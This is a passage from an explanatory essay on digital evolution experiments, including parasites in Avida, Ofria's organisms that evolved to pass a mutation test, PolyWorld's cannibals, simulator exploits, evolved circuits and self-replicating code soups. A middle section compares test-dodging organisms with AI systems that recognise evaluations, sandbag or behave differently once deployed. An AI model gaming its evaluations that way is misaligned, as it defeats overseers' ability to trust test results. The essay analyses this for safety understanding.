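In other runs, hosts evolved against parasites that could not adapt to them. One version used a fixed mixture of parasites taken from the middle of an earlier run, and another replayed the changes in the parasite population from an earlier run. Hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than when the parasites could evolve in response. Removing the parasites halfway through a run also produced hosts of intermediate complexity.

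Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues (2026) later found a similar effect with different software in *Saved by the Symbiont*. Their parasites made hosts more likely to die during periodic bouts of stress. When the bouts were frequent and the parasites harmful, hosts evolved the hardest functions significantly more often than when the parasites had no effect on survival. When the researchers killed hosts at random at similar rates, the three hardest functions never evolved. Infrequent stress with milder parasites had no clear effect.

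Johnson and colleagues limited each organism to one type of function, so no parasite could keep its old ones. Their hosts often switched back and forth between hard and simple functions. This fits the explanation that Zaman's hosts kept advancing because individual parasites retained several functions.

### What the experimenters supplied

Zaman, Devangam and Ofria built much of this parasitic relationship into the experiment. They started their runs with a ready-made parasite, an 80-instruction program that could copy itself and perform NOT. They also provided the inject instruction, the rule about matching functions and the limit of one parasite per host. They gave hosts no instructions for creating additional processes, because a host that ran several at once might have defended itself by diluting the parasite's share of the processor.

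The researchers also set the share that a parasite took. At 100 per cent, parasites killed their hosts, and the two populations rose and fell like predators and prey. At 50 per cent, both populations settled at stable levels. The parasites could not evolve to take a different share, so these experiments did not test whether selection would have favoured parasites that took less.

Evolution determined which functions hosts and parasites performed and how many the parasites kept, and it also changed how readily hosts could switch functions. Mutations that exchanged one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. One such mutation could free a host from its current parasites.

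Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs in the 2014 study. In all but one of those runs, the hosts had already evolved EQU or the next hardest type of function.

Avida's parasites are weaker evidence than Tierra's that theft arises unprompted, because people introduced them, but they are better evidence of how hosts respond. Theft slowed the hosts down but also favoured those with new abilities. Comparing these hosts with parasite-free populations shows that the parasites caused the difference.

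### Ofria's test

Ofria encountered another kind of unintended behaviour while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. His account appears in Lehman and colleagues' collection of researchers' anecdotes. Organisms can do well under heavy mutation by performing functions that speed up their copying or having programs that mutations are less likely to break. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving.

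He set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant by itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Copying rates stayed constant at first, as he expected, but later began to rise.

Ofria eventually noticed that the test always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. In the population, they received other numbers and copied themselves faster than their parents had. The system deleted only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents in the test, so it did not delete these organisms.

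The rule had to let through slow and apparently sterile mutants, because Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstood harmful mutations. Avida also has no sure way to identify a program that will never copy itself. Ofria and Wilke explain that the test environment runs a program until it produces a viable offspring or reaches a time limit, and treats a program with no offspring by then as dead.

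He then drew the test's inputs at random from the same distribution organisms encountered in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now only sometimes performed the functions that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the population.

Ofria's third attempt worked. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the population itself and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

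The first part of the story is slightly different in the 2005 Discover article, where the organisms stopped processing numbers when they received the test inputs. They would have lost their extra speed but might still have copied themselves. Either response would have let a mutant pass the test. Neither account gives the number of runs or the code of an organism that did this, so the case rests on Ofria's description and is much less well documented than the parasite experiments.

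### Why selection was enough

Ofria told *Discover* that the organisms had tricked him, but nothing in his account requires an organism to have had a plan. If we set the parent's copying rate at 1, the possible mutants look like this:

| Mutant | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster everywhere | 2 | 2 | Deleted |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | Stays, with no advantage |
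| Slower everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays, but tends to die out |
| Stops on the test's inputs, faster otherwise | 0 | 2 | Stays and spreads |

Only the last mutant passes the test and also copies itself faster than its rivals. Avida's organisms already read input numbers, and their language has instructions that compare two stored numbers and act on the result. A mutation could therefore make copying depend on a number that happened to occur in the test. Most such mutations would be useless, but selection would preserve the rare one that stopped copying on the test's inputs and allowed faster copying elsewhere. The test helped these mutants spread by deleting competitors that copied quickly under all conditions.

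Random inputs removed the cue, but each mutant still had to pass only one test. Suppose a function doubles copying speed and a mutant performs it half the time, perhaps because its code responds to only some random inputs. The mutant has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the test. If it survives, it and its descendants copy themselves at an average of 1.5 times the parent's rate, and the system does not test those descendants unless they mutate.

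More tests would have reduced the problem but not removed it. A mutant that performed the function half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts. One that performed it 5 per cent of the time would pass all ten in about 60 per cent of attempts, though its average advantage would be only 5 per cent. Ofria's final method avoided this problem because it measured organisms in the population where the extra speed benefited them.

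Similar behaviour has turned up elsewhere, in programs from a 2026 experiment that halted early when the system validated them.

### The comparison with AI evaluations

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, presents Ofria's case as a real example of a danger described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his scenario, an AI with harmful goals behaves well in a controlled environment so that people will release it. Mark Xu, sharing the post on the forum LessWrong, connects it to AI systems that acquire their own objectives in training. Such a system might realise that it is being tested, pass the test, and behave differently once deployed.

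The first adaptation supports part of this comparison. Ofria's organisms behaved differently under test, and the test selected for that difference. Because they hid an ability, they are more like an AI that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills than one that feigns good conduct. The second adaptation is a poorer match. Once the test used the same distribution of inputs as the population, the organisms had no cue to respond to, and they behaved in the same variable way in both places. The closest equivalent would be an AI that misbehaves so rarely that a short evaluation misses it. A more realistic evaluation would not solve that problem, but a longer one could help, as could monitoring the system in use.

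Bostrom's scenario also depends on foresight, which the organisms lacked. Their response to the test inputs evolved over many generations, while the system deleted other mutants. If Ofria had switched to a different set of fixed inputs, the existing organisms would probably have failed until new mutations arose. An AI that plans might recognise an unfamiliar test the first time, though it might still behave no differently. The organisms that spread were by definition those whose behaviour differed or varied, so we can't use them to estimate how often a capable AI would choose to deceive its testers.

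Ofria's result required two opposing selection pressures. The test deleted organisms that copied themselves quickly, but such organisms otherwise spread through the population. AI developers apply something like the first pressure when they discard or retrain systems that fail an evaluation. The second exists only if the behaviour that fails the evaluation also helps a system persist or spread after release. For an ordinary AI model, that depends largely on what its developers and customers reward. An agent that pays for its own computing could face the second pressure more directly if behaviour that fails an evaluation also earns it money.

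## Simulated worlds that leaked energy, and circuits that used their surroundings

In a full Tierra or Avida world, programs competed for a roughly fixed supply of processor time. PolyWorld, a simulated ecosystem that Larry Yaeger built at Apple Computer in the early 1990s, ran on simulated energy instead. In an early version, every birth created some of that energy from nothing.

### Creatures with an energy budget

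Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat world where food grows at random and up to about 300 creatures move around. Each creature sees a strip of coloured pixels, which feeds into a small neural network that controls seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and lighting up the front of the body. When two creatures overlap and both are trying to mate, the simulator combines their genes, adds mutations and puts a child in the world, whereas Tierra's programs copy their own code.

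Every behaviour, including eating, uses energy, and so does every neuron. A creature has two stores of energy, and food refills both. Attacks drain only one, called health-energy, and the creature dies when that reaches zero. Its body then turns into food containing whatever is left in the other store, so a creature killed in a fight can still provide plenty of energy to one that eats it.

A run may need a built-in score to get started. If too many creatures die, the simulator adds new ones, some bred from those that scored best at eating, mating, moving and staying alive. Once births alone sustain the population, the simulator stops adding creatures, and from then on there is "no fitness function except survival".

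### One birth and one meal

In the early version, parents gave their offspring no energy, and the simulator supplied it to each newborn instead. The populations that evolved hardly moved. The creatures stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate them. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". On a later web page, *Polyworld Movies*, he recalls that for a while every population he got was like this, and that he began to worry.

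He fixed this by making each parent give a fraction of its remaining energy to the newborn. One of the parent's genes set the fraction. In the accounts below, two parents produce a child, and one parent then kills and eats the child. The figures are invented and combine the two energy stores into one.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' energy at the start | 200 | 200 |
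| Cost of mating | −4 | −4 |
| Parents' gift to the newborn (30 per cent each) | 0 | −60 |
| Cost of killing and eating it | −6 | −6 |
| Energy gained from the body | +60 | +60 |
| Parents' energy at the end | 250 | 190 |

Before the repair, the pair gains 50 units each time it does this and could live without any other food. Afterwards, it loses ten.

The repair stops the pair from creating energy, but one parent can still gain energy by eating the child, because it takes what the other contributed. In this example, the parent that eats the child finishes with 122 units and the other with 68. A parent whose genes made it contribute less would gain even more. Yaeger noted that creatures might come to differ in how much they gave their offspring, but he had not yet set up PolyWorld to look for this.

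The rules may also have allowed a smaller energy leak. The experimenter could set a minimum energy value for dead bodies, so a creature that died with almost no energy could provide more as food than it had left.

Yaeger's two accounts differ slightly on what happened after the repair. In the original paper, he reports occasional flare-ups of the cannibal behaviour near the corners of the world, where creatures that steered badly tended to collect. On the web page, he says he still saw clusters and moving swarms but never saw the static cannibal populations again.

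The accounts also differ on why the behaviour helped the creatures. The web page emphasises that children were an excellent source of energy. In the paper, Yaeger says he removed the food that dead creatures left behind and found that similar populations still evolved. He concluded that the main benefit of staying together was a ready supply of mates. The test shows the creatures did not need to eat each other to live this way, but it does not rule out energy created at birth as a cause. Yaeger doesn't say whether he ran the test before or after the repair. If he ran it before, newborns would still have arrived with energy that their parents had not given up, and a family line might have lasted by breeding early and hardly eating.

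Other self-sustaining populations, also selected only for survival, lived quite differently. In a world with plenty of food and no barriers, creatures ran straight ahead, always trying to eat and mate. Another population circled the edge of the world, where its members met mates and fed on others that had died along the route. These "edge runners" multiplied until they reached the limit on population size, which kept creatures with other habits from reproducing. That is ordinary competition for space rather than resource grabbing. Selection for survival favoured whatever way of living took little energy in a particular world, which included eating offspring when parents spent no energy producing them.

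### Bodies that moved on simulator errors

PolyWorld's cannibals kept their population going through their own births. The evolved bodies and circuits in the rest of this section came from searches that selected candidates by score. They did not need energy to stay alive, and an unintended source of it helped them only if it raised their score. They show how selection can exploit something a designer left unguarded, but they provide little direct evidence about the effects of having to persist.

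Lehman and colleagues' collection, which also includes Ofria's story about his test environment, describes several such searches. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with neural networks driving the joints. He first scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would learn to crawl or walk. Instead they evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over, and some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. The simulated physics was working correctly. The score didn't subtract the potential energy a tall body starts with, much as PolyWorld didn't subtract a newborn's energy from its parents. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before he began measuring.

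His swimming creatures exploited an actual error in the simulator, which advanced in short time steps using the Euler method. This method treats speeds and forces as constant within each step, which is accurate enough for slow movements but not for fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the basic Euler method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.03, the weight gains about 0.09 per cent per step. If it bounces ten times as fast, it gains 9 per cent per step and more than doubles its energy in nine steps. Sims's swimmers were more complicated than a spring, but some of them also exploited fast motion, moving through the water at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies.

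When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to knock the corners of two of their body parts together. This triggered a fault in the collision code, which threw the creatures into the air. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims patched such flaws and that his creatures then evolved realistic ways of moving, but they don't describe the patches. The usual remedy for errors from Euler integration is to take shorter time steps or use a more accurate method.

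Nick Cheney's team had a similar problem with simulated soft robots, which were built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator chose the length of its time step from the number of cells in the body, using longer steps for smaller bodies. It worked like this:

1. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator used long steps.
2. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
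3. The simulator corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, which added energy.
4. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step. The flaw resembles the one in Tierra that gave a program extra processor time for claiming memory it left empty. In both cases, the environment based a setting on a measurement that the evolving program or body could change.

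Fixing one flaw sometimes exposed another. Peter Krcah scored simulated creatures on how high their centre of gravity rose, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head. They toppled over, swung their feet into the air and scored nearly ten times as high as before. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the model was corrected, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

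### Circuits that used the room around them

A simulator contains only the physics programmed into it. Evolving real circuits removes that limit, because any physical effect that changes a circuit's behaviour can also change its score.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose connections software could reset. He gave an evolutionary search a corner of the chip containing 100 logic cells and asked for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. He didn't provide a clock, which would have made the task easy. The circuit therefore had to time cycles lasting a tenth of a millisecond or more using cells that responded within a few nanoseconds, tens of thousands of times faster.

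The search began with 50 random circuits, none of which could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but holding the output of one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. He suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

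Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C that the population had experienced while evolving. When he warmed the chip beyond that range with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows, the output began to contain brief errors. Lehman and colleagues, who retell this experiment, are therefore only loosely correct that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

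The circuit also depended only partly on the patch of silicon where it evolved. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations performance had fully recovered. He did not test a second chip.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search that went further beyond its intended components. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal at that frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches to connect them. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone could not guide the search. He therefore also rewarded stronger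 output, even if it was only noise.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell don't say how many of the remaining ten runs ended this way.

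The computers lost nothing when a circuit picked up their signals, so this was not theft, but the circuits did raise their scores in a way Layzell had not intended. He could have prevented this by shielding the board, measuring for longer or no longer rewarding noise, but rewarding noise had helped the search get started.

Other circuits depended on equipment nobody had considered part of the experiment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that simulated evolution could hardly produce a new kind of sensor such as the radio, because a programmer must specify in advance everything that can affect a simulated sensor. Ray relied on the same limit when he counted on Tierra's virtual machine to contain its programs, whereas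 Layzell's circuits could use anything that reached the board.

### What a collection of surprises can show

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors gave first-hand accounts and became co-authors, which makes the collection more reliable than the versions researchers had passed on by word of mouth. Thompson was not a co-author, and the collection's retelling of his experiment is less precise than his own paper.

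The collection is good evidence that these exploits happened and of how they worked, but it cannot show how often they happen. The organisers asked for surprises and received 90 submissions, but nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd occurred. Some of the 32 anecdotes describe legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, rather than exploits. In one, an organism counted its steps to stop exactly at the end of a trail of food.

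Lehman and colleagues argue that the number and variety of the stories suggest that surprise is common. They explain, reasonably, that published papers would hide this because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. The published record probably makes exploits look rarer than they are, though a collection of the best stories has the opposite bias. Their proposed survey of researchers would help, but it would miss exploits that nobody noticed.

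Yaeger's account of PolyWorld has a similar gap, which matters more here because his creatures had to sustain themselves. He describes only the runs in which a population did so, and he doesn't say how many of those runs produced cannibals before or after the repair. He writes that his measuring tools were mainly for building intuition. The energy used in a birth and gained from a meal explains why newborns that took no energy from their parents would favour cannibals, but the evidence that the repair largely removed the cannibals is Yaeger's observation of his own simulations.

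## Replicators that arose from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, and the Avida experiments also started from programs that could already copy themselves. Other researchers filled a computer's memory with random code to see whether any of it would begin to copy itself. Nobody designed how these programs reproduced, so the way they took space or processor time from each other depended on the rules of their world and on selection.

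### Coreworld and Amoeba

One of the earliest attempts, which became known as Coreworld, was based on Core War, a game in which players' programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (*Core-Evolution*, 1989) filled a ring of 3,584 memory addresses with random instructions. Each address had a small supply of computing resources that refilled over time, and an instruction could run only if enough was available nearby. When the supply refilled slowly, nothing very viable developed.

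In one run with a faster supply, two kinds of instruction came to fill more than a third of the memory. One copied instructions and the other started extra processes, so together they kept the mixture growing and running. The mixture spread and altered whatever it reached, though it never made an exact copy of itself. Hand-written programs, including some designed for Core War, were too brittle to survive there.

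However, the researchers had added an eight-instruction program that could copy itself, so this run did not start from pure randomness. The program's damaged descendants left copying loops around the memory. Runs without the program mostly produced simple loops.

Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories got self-copying programs from random code. His system, Amoeba, began with 40 random programs and added more if none of them could reproduce. According to a SIGNAL Magazine article that Harper (1996) reposted to a mailing list, about one random program in 10,000 could copy itself. The rate was this high partly because Pargellis supplied instructions so powerful that a program needed only five to reproduce. Viruses of two or three instructions also appeared and relied on other programs to reproduce. Some programs captured a neighbour's processor and used its time. As in Tierra, the rules did not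 prevent this.

In a later version, a program needed nine essential instructions to copy itself on its own. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) describes colonies whose members had only seven. Neighbours shared the pointers that track which instruction a processor is running, so each member did not need the code for keeping its own pointer. Tierra's social programs had saved space in a similar way.

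In *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017), Greenbaum and Pargellis found that self-copying programs emerged in stages. Some instructions first became more common than others, then short pieces of code spread through the memory, and finally some of these pieces combined into programs that could reproduce.

### Joining, running and splitting tapes

The 2024 experiments by Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues at Google used a simpler world with no ancestor and no score. The soup contained thousands of "tapes", each a string of 64 random bytes, and the system repeated three steps:

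1. It picked two tapes at random and joined them end to end.
2. It ran the resulting 128 bytes as a single program, up to a limit on the number of steps.
3. It cut the result in half and returned both tapes to the soup.

Occasionally the system also changed a byte at random. The programming language had instructions for moving two heads along the tape, changing a byte, copying a byte from one head to the other, and repeating a stretch of code, but none for copying a whole program, allocating memory or separating a parent from its offspring. If the heads are 64 bytes apart, a short loop that copies a byte and moves both heads forward will eventually write the first tape over the second.

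Random tapes rarely contained such a loop. In an essay for Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas explains that only seven of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the system skipped the others. A random tape therefore contained fewer than two instructions on average, and most early interactions changed nothing.

He describes one run in which imperfect copiers began overwriting each other after about two million interactions, producing short-lived mixtures. After about 5.6 million, a program that copied the whole tape suddenly appeared and took over. Each interaction went from a few operations to thousands, because copying requires a loop that runs many times.

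Evolution continued after the takeover. New replicators sometimes arose inside a tape that was already copying itself, and some made several copies of themselves in one interaction. When mutations occurred, these extra replicators could make their "host" more resistant to damage. Agüera y Arcas's colleague Alex Mordvintsev also built a version on a grid, where each tape interacted only with its neighbours. Successive waves of replicators spread across the grid.

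### How the first replicator appears

Agüera y Arcas argues in the essay that replicators formed when small pieces of proliferating code combined, and that this mattered far more than random mutation. He and four Google colleagues have since found evidence against part of this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) asked in *BFF* whether interactions between tapes were an especially good way to find the first replicator.

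The 2024 experiments detected replicators only after they had taken over, when the soup was full of similar tapes and became much easier to compress. Knierim's team built a test for individual programs. It pairs a program with random bytes, then pairs the resulting copy with new random bytes, and continues for five rounds. The program passes if at least 48 of its 64 byte positions stay consistent across repeated trials.

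With this test, the researchers could compare the original soup with a process that simply generated random tapes and checked each one.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Tapes interacted as in the original soup | 5 million |
| Random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random tapes, using the mix of bytes that interacting tapes write | 1.7 million |
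| Random tapes, about half of their bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with an extra byte value that helps align the heads | 94,000 |

The figure for the original soup is an average over 100 runs and corresponds to 2.5 million interactions, since each interaction can change two programs. Replicators appeared about six times as fast through interaction as through generating completely random tapes. They appeared faster still in random tapes with the same mix of bytes as the soup, so the change in that mix is enough to explain the advantage. This change resembles the first stage that Greenbaum and Pargellis observed in Amoeba.

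Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, because a program can't spread without reaching other tapes. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces of code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared in these soups but did not take over. Even in the ordinary soup, a replicator could die out before spreading far.

### Copying by overwriting

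The number and length of the tapes in the soup never change, so unlike Tierra, it has no free memory for offspring. A tape can copy itself only by writing over its partner, so every successful copy destroys at least part of another program. Tapes therefore take space by reproducing, without needing a separate drive to acquire it.

Suppose a soup holds 1,000 tapes, and one of them copies itself over its partner whenever it comes first in a pair. The other tapes do nothing. The replicator comes first about once in every 1,000 interactions, and each copy it makes can do the same. If we ignore mutations and bad luck, the replicators fill half the soup after about 7,000 interactions. They would spread the same way even if space had no use beyond holding copies.

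Overwriting does more damage than Tierra's original parasites did, but it is ordinary competition for places rather than resource grabbing. Programs in the basic soup had little else to take, since every interaction had the same limit on steps. Jha and colleagues later added energy that programs could steal from each other.

The result therefore applies most directly to software that spreads by copying itself onto computers already in use. An AI agent could persist by continuing to run on one machine, without having to keep displacing other programs. Ettore Randazzo and Luca Versari, two of the researchers who worked on the 2024 paper *Computational Life*, were cautious in an interview about drawing conclusions from it for AI safety.

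### Rewarding programs for doing sums

In July 2026 a Google team that included Agüera y Arcas, Randazzo and the lead author, Francesco Cicala, gave such programs a task to see whether self-copying and problem-solving could evolve together from random code. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* describes the experiment, which used 32-byte programs written in the instruction set of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs had to evolve loops to calculate anything more complicated than a linear function.

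The researchers divided 524,288 programs among 32 separate grids, called niches. Each niche had its own polynomial for its programs to calculate, such as 2n, n² or n³. In every round, each program had a one in 64 chance of having a random byte replaced. The system then selected programs for "validation", running each one alone and checking its answers for three inputs between 0 and 15.

A program that failed validation had a 0.3 probability of interacting with a partner. For a program that passed, the probability was 1, minus a penalty for running time. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it came from anywhere in the population. The system joined the two programs, ran them and split them, as in the 2024 soup.

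Solving the polynomial gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but even a perfect solver could not spread unless its code also wrote itself over a partner. This is because these programs, unlike Avida's organisms, did not start out able to reproduce.

### Why the first replicators displaced the solvers

The first replicators to take over, which Cicala and colleagues call "Load–Push", used a chain of instructions that load two bytes and then push them into the partner's memory. The chain has no loop, so it fills all 32 bytes of the program and leaves no room for code that solves a polynomial.

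As these replicators spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Passing validation did not stop a neighbour from overwriting a program that solved its task but could not copy itself. Load–Push replicators failed validation and interacted less often, but they made copies when they did interact.

A more compact type later replaced them. It used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. A program can prepare and run LDIR in as few as four bytes, which leaves 28 for other code. Both types overwrote a 32-byte partner with each copy, so the compact type won by using its own space better rather than by taking less from other programs.

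Random mutations were less likely to hit the code needed for copying in compact replicators. Their spare bytes could also hold a solution to the task, which could more than triple a program's chance of interacting. As compact replicators spread, the number of solved tasks recovered and then rose.

Without any tasks, the first advantage was still enough for the compact type to win, but the change took longer. Every selected program interacted when there were no tasks, so a lower rate of interaction doesn't explain the delay. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a third kind of replicator evolved that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It consistently replaced Load–Push when there were tasks, but without them the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

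Migration between niches was also essential. Programs in isolated niches solved only linear polynomials, whereas occasional interactions let programs build on solutions to simpler tasks.

Even compact copying code left less room for useful work. In a control experiment, the system copied the programs, so they could use all 32 bytes for calculation and their offspring had no copying errors beyond ordinary mutation. On average, more than 96 per cent of runs solved a given quadratic task, compared with about 50 to 60 per cent when programs had to copy themselves. For cubic tasks, the figures were 21 to 31 per cent when the system did the copying and 4 to 7 per cent when programs did.

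### The price of running during validation

The penalty for running time applied only to programs that passed validation. Their probability of interacting was

p = 1 − C × k / 512

where k is the average number of steps the program took in its three validation runs, 512 is the most it could take, and C sets the size of the penalty. The usual value of C was 0.3. Steps taken during an interaction cost nothing.

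One evolved program calculated 2n in 55 steps, 46 of which it spent copying itself into the empty memory beside it. The system discarded this copy after validation. With C at 0.3, the program's probability of interacting was 1 − 0.3 × 55/512, or about 0.968. The table compares it with other programs, including a hypothetical version that skips the useless copying.

| Program | Steps in validation | Probability, C = 0.3 | Probability, C = 0.7 |
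|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 2n and copies itself | 55 | 0.968 | 0.925 |
| Calculates 2n without copying itself (imaginary) | 9 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Calculates n² without copying itself | 26 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| Gets the right answer but never halts | 512 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Fails | Any number | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Halting at all produced by far the largest saving. At the highest penalty, a program that solved its task and then kept running did no better than one that failed. Programs consistently evolved to halt once they had the answer, and took fewer steps as the penalty increased.

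Skipping the copy saved much less. A program that never copied itself would save steps in validation but leave no offspring, so it could gain only by skipping the copy during validation and still copying itself during interactions.

The experiment happened to provide a way to do this. During validation, the system put the input number in a small store called register D, so D was non-zero for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. During interactions, D always started at zero. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted when D was non-zero and kept running when it was zero.

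The program that calculated n² used the same cue to control its copying. When D was non-zero, the processor read the two bytes of the LDIR instruction as part of a different instruction, so it didn't copy the program. When D was zero, the program jumped back to a slightly different starting point, so the processor read the same two bytes as LDIR and copied the program.

To see whether the penalty encouraged conditional halting, Cicala and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of eight values of C, from 0 to 0.7. Among the programs that gave a correct answer in each run, they measured the share that halted only under validation conditions. Across the 800 runs, the rank correlation between this share and the penalty was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, and its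 square suggests that the penalty accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in rank. The penalty correlated much more strongly with the total number of steps, at −0.61.

These programs resemble Ofria's organisms, which behaved differently when they received his test's inputs, but these programs did not hide an ability or evade the purpose of the test. They solved the polynomial, and the copying they skipped would have achieved nothing. But the penalty favoured saving steps only where the system counted them. To reduce overall processor time, the researchers would have needed to penalise interactions too.

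Putting a random number in register D during interactions would have removed this cue, but another cue would have remained, because the memory beside a program was full of zeros during validation and held a partner's code during an interaction.

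## When stealing energy was possible but stayed limited

In the earlier random soups, programs could take little from each other except space. Jha and colleagues made programs run on energy and gave them an instruction for stealing it. Self-copying programs again evolved from random code. Some of them stole, but in most of the experiments thieves stayed a minority on average. This happened even when partners met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters, conditions under which standard models of cooperation predict that cheats will take over.

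### Energy that set the pace

Each soup held 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes, written in an extended version of the Z80 instruction set. In every round, the system gave each program 24 units of energy and paired it with another program. No program could hold more than 255 units. The partner could come from anywhere in the population in "well-mixed" runs, but was one of four neighbours on a grid in local runs.

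The system joined each pair of programs into a ring of 64 bytes. Each program had its own processor, which started at that program's first byte and could read and write anywhere on the ring. Every instruction used one unit of energy, and a program's speed depended on its share of the pair's energy. As in the earlier soups, programs reproduced by overwriting their partners. When the system split the ring, each half kept its remaining energy.

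The new instruction, STEAL, took energy from a program's partner and gave the program 80 per cent of it; the rest disappeared. In some runs the researchers fixed the size of each theft, and in others programs could change it.

### What one theft was worth

Jha and colleagues estimate that an efficient hand-written program can copy itself in 11 instructions. It would spend 11 of its 24 units of energy and keep 13. Suppose each theft takes 16 units from the partner, and the thief gains 12.8 of them. The table shows how much energy a program gains or loses in one round.

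| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals once |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
| Program steals once | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

The programs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 12.8 units by stealing, whether or not its partner steals, but both end up with less if they both steal than if neither does.

Mutual theft drains a pair of programs only if they steal repeatedly. If each steals once, both still gain 9.8 units. Each further exchange of thefts reduces each program's gain by 3.2 units, or 4.2 if we count the unit needed to execute STEAL, which the table leaves out. With that unit included, both programs still have a small net gain after three exchanges and a net loss after four.

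The figure of 11 units of energy per copy may be too low. In an interaction that Jha and colleagues trace step by step, an evolved program uses one unit for each of the 32 bytes it writes. At that rate, a full copy takes more energy than a round supplies, so programs have to draw on stored energy. Stealing would still yield 12.8 units, but the surpluses in the table would shrink or disappear.

### Why theft might limit itself

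Jha and colleagues argue that heavy theft is self-defeating. Thieves destroy energy. In the paper's mathematical model, a pair with less energy takes longer to finish, so mutations have more time to damage the code. If the energy runs out before a thief has finished copying itself, the ring splits into two garbled programs.

Programs that don't steal can save energy between rounds. With a surplus of 13 units a round, a program could go from 24 units to the maximum in 18 rounds if no other program robbed or overwrote it. It would then start out executing about 91 per cent of the instructions against a thief with only 24 units.

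The model also gives a limit beyond which thieves starve. Suppose a thief needs L steps to copy itself, steals δ units at every step and keeps a fraction α of what it takes. If each program starts with ε units, the thief cannot finish when

2ε < L × (1 + (1 − α)δ).

If two organisms have 24 units of energy each and theft is 80 per cent efficient, one can steal at most about 17 units per step over 11 steps. Stealing 16 units per step would use up 46.2 of the pair's 48 units, while stealing 32 would require 81.4.

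But this calculation lets the victim's energy fall below zero, which the rules of the soup forbid. A victim with 24 units can lose only 24, and only 4.8 of those disappear. The thief would have 43.2 units before spending any on its own instructions, easily enough for an 11-step copy. The argument works better for two thieves, since they can repeatedly steal the same energy from each other and lose a fifth of it each time. Saved energy would also raise the limit.

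In the traced interaction, the thief failed in another way. It started with 157 units, and its opponent, which did not steal, started with 200.

1. The thief stole 16 units.
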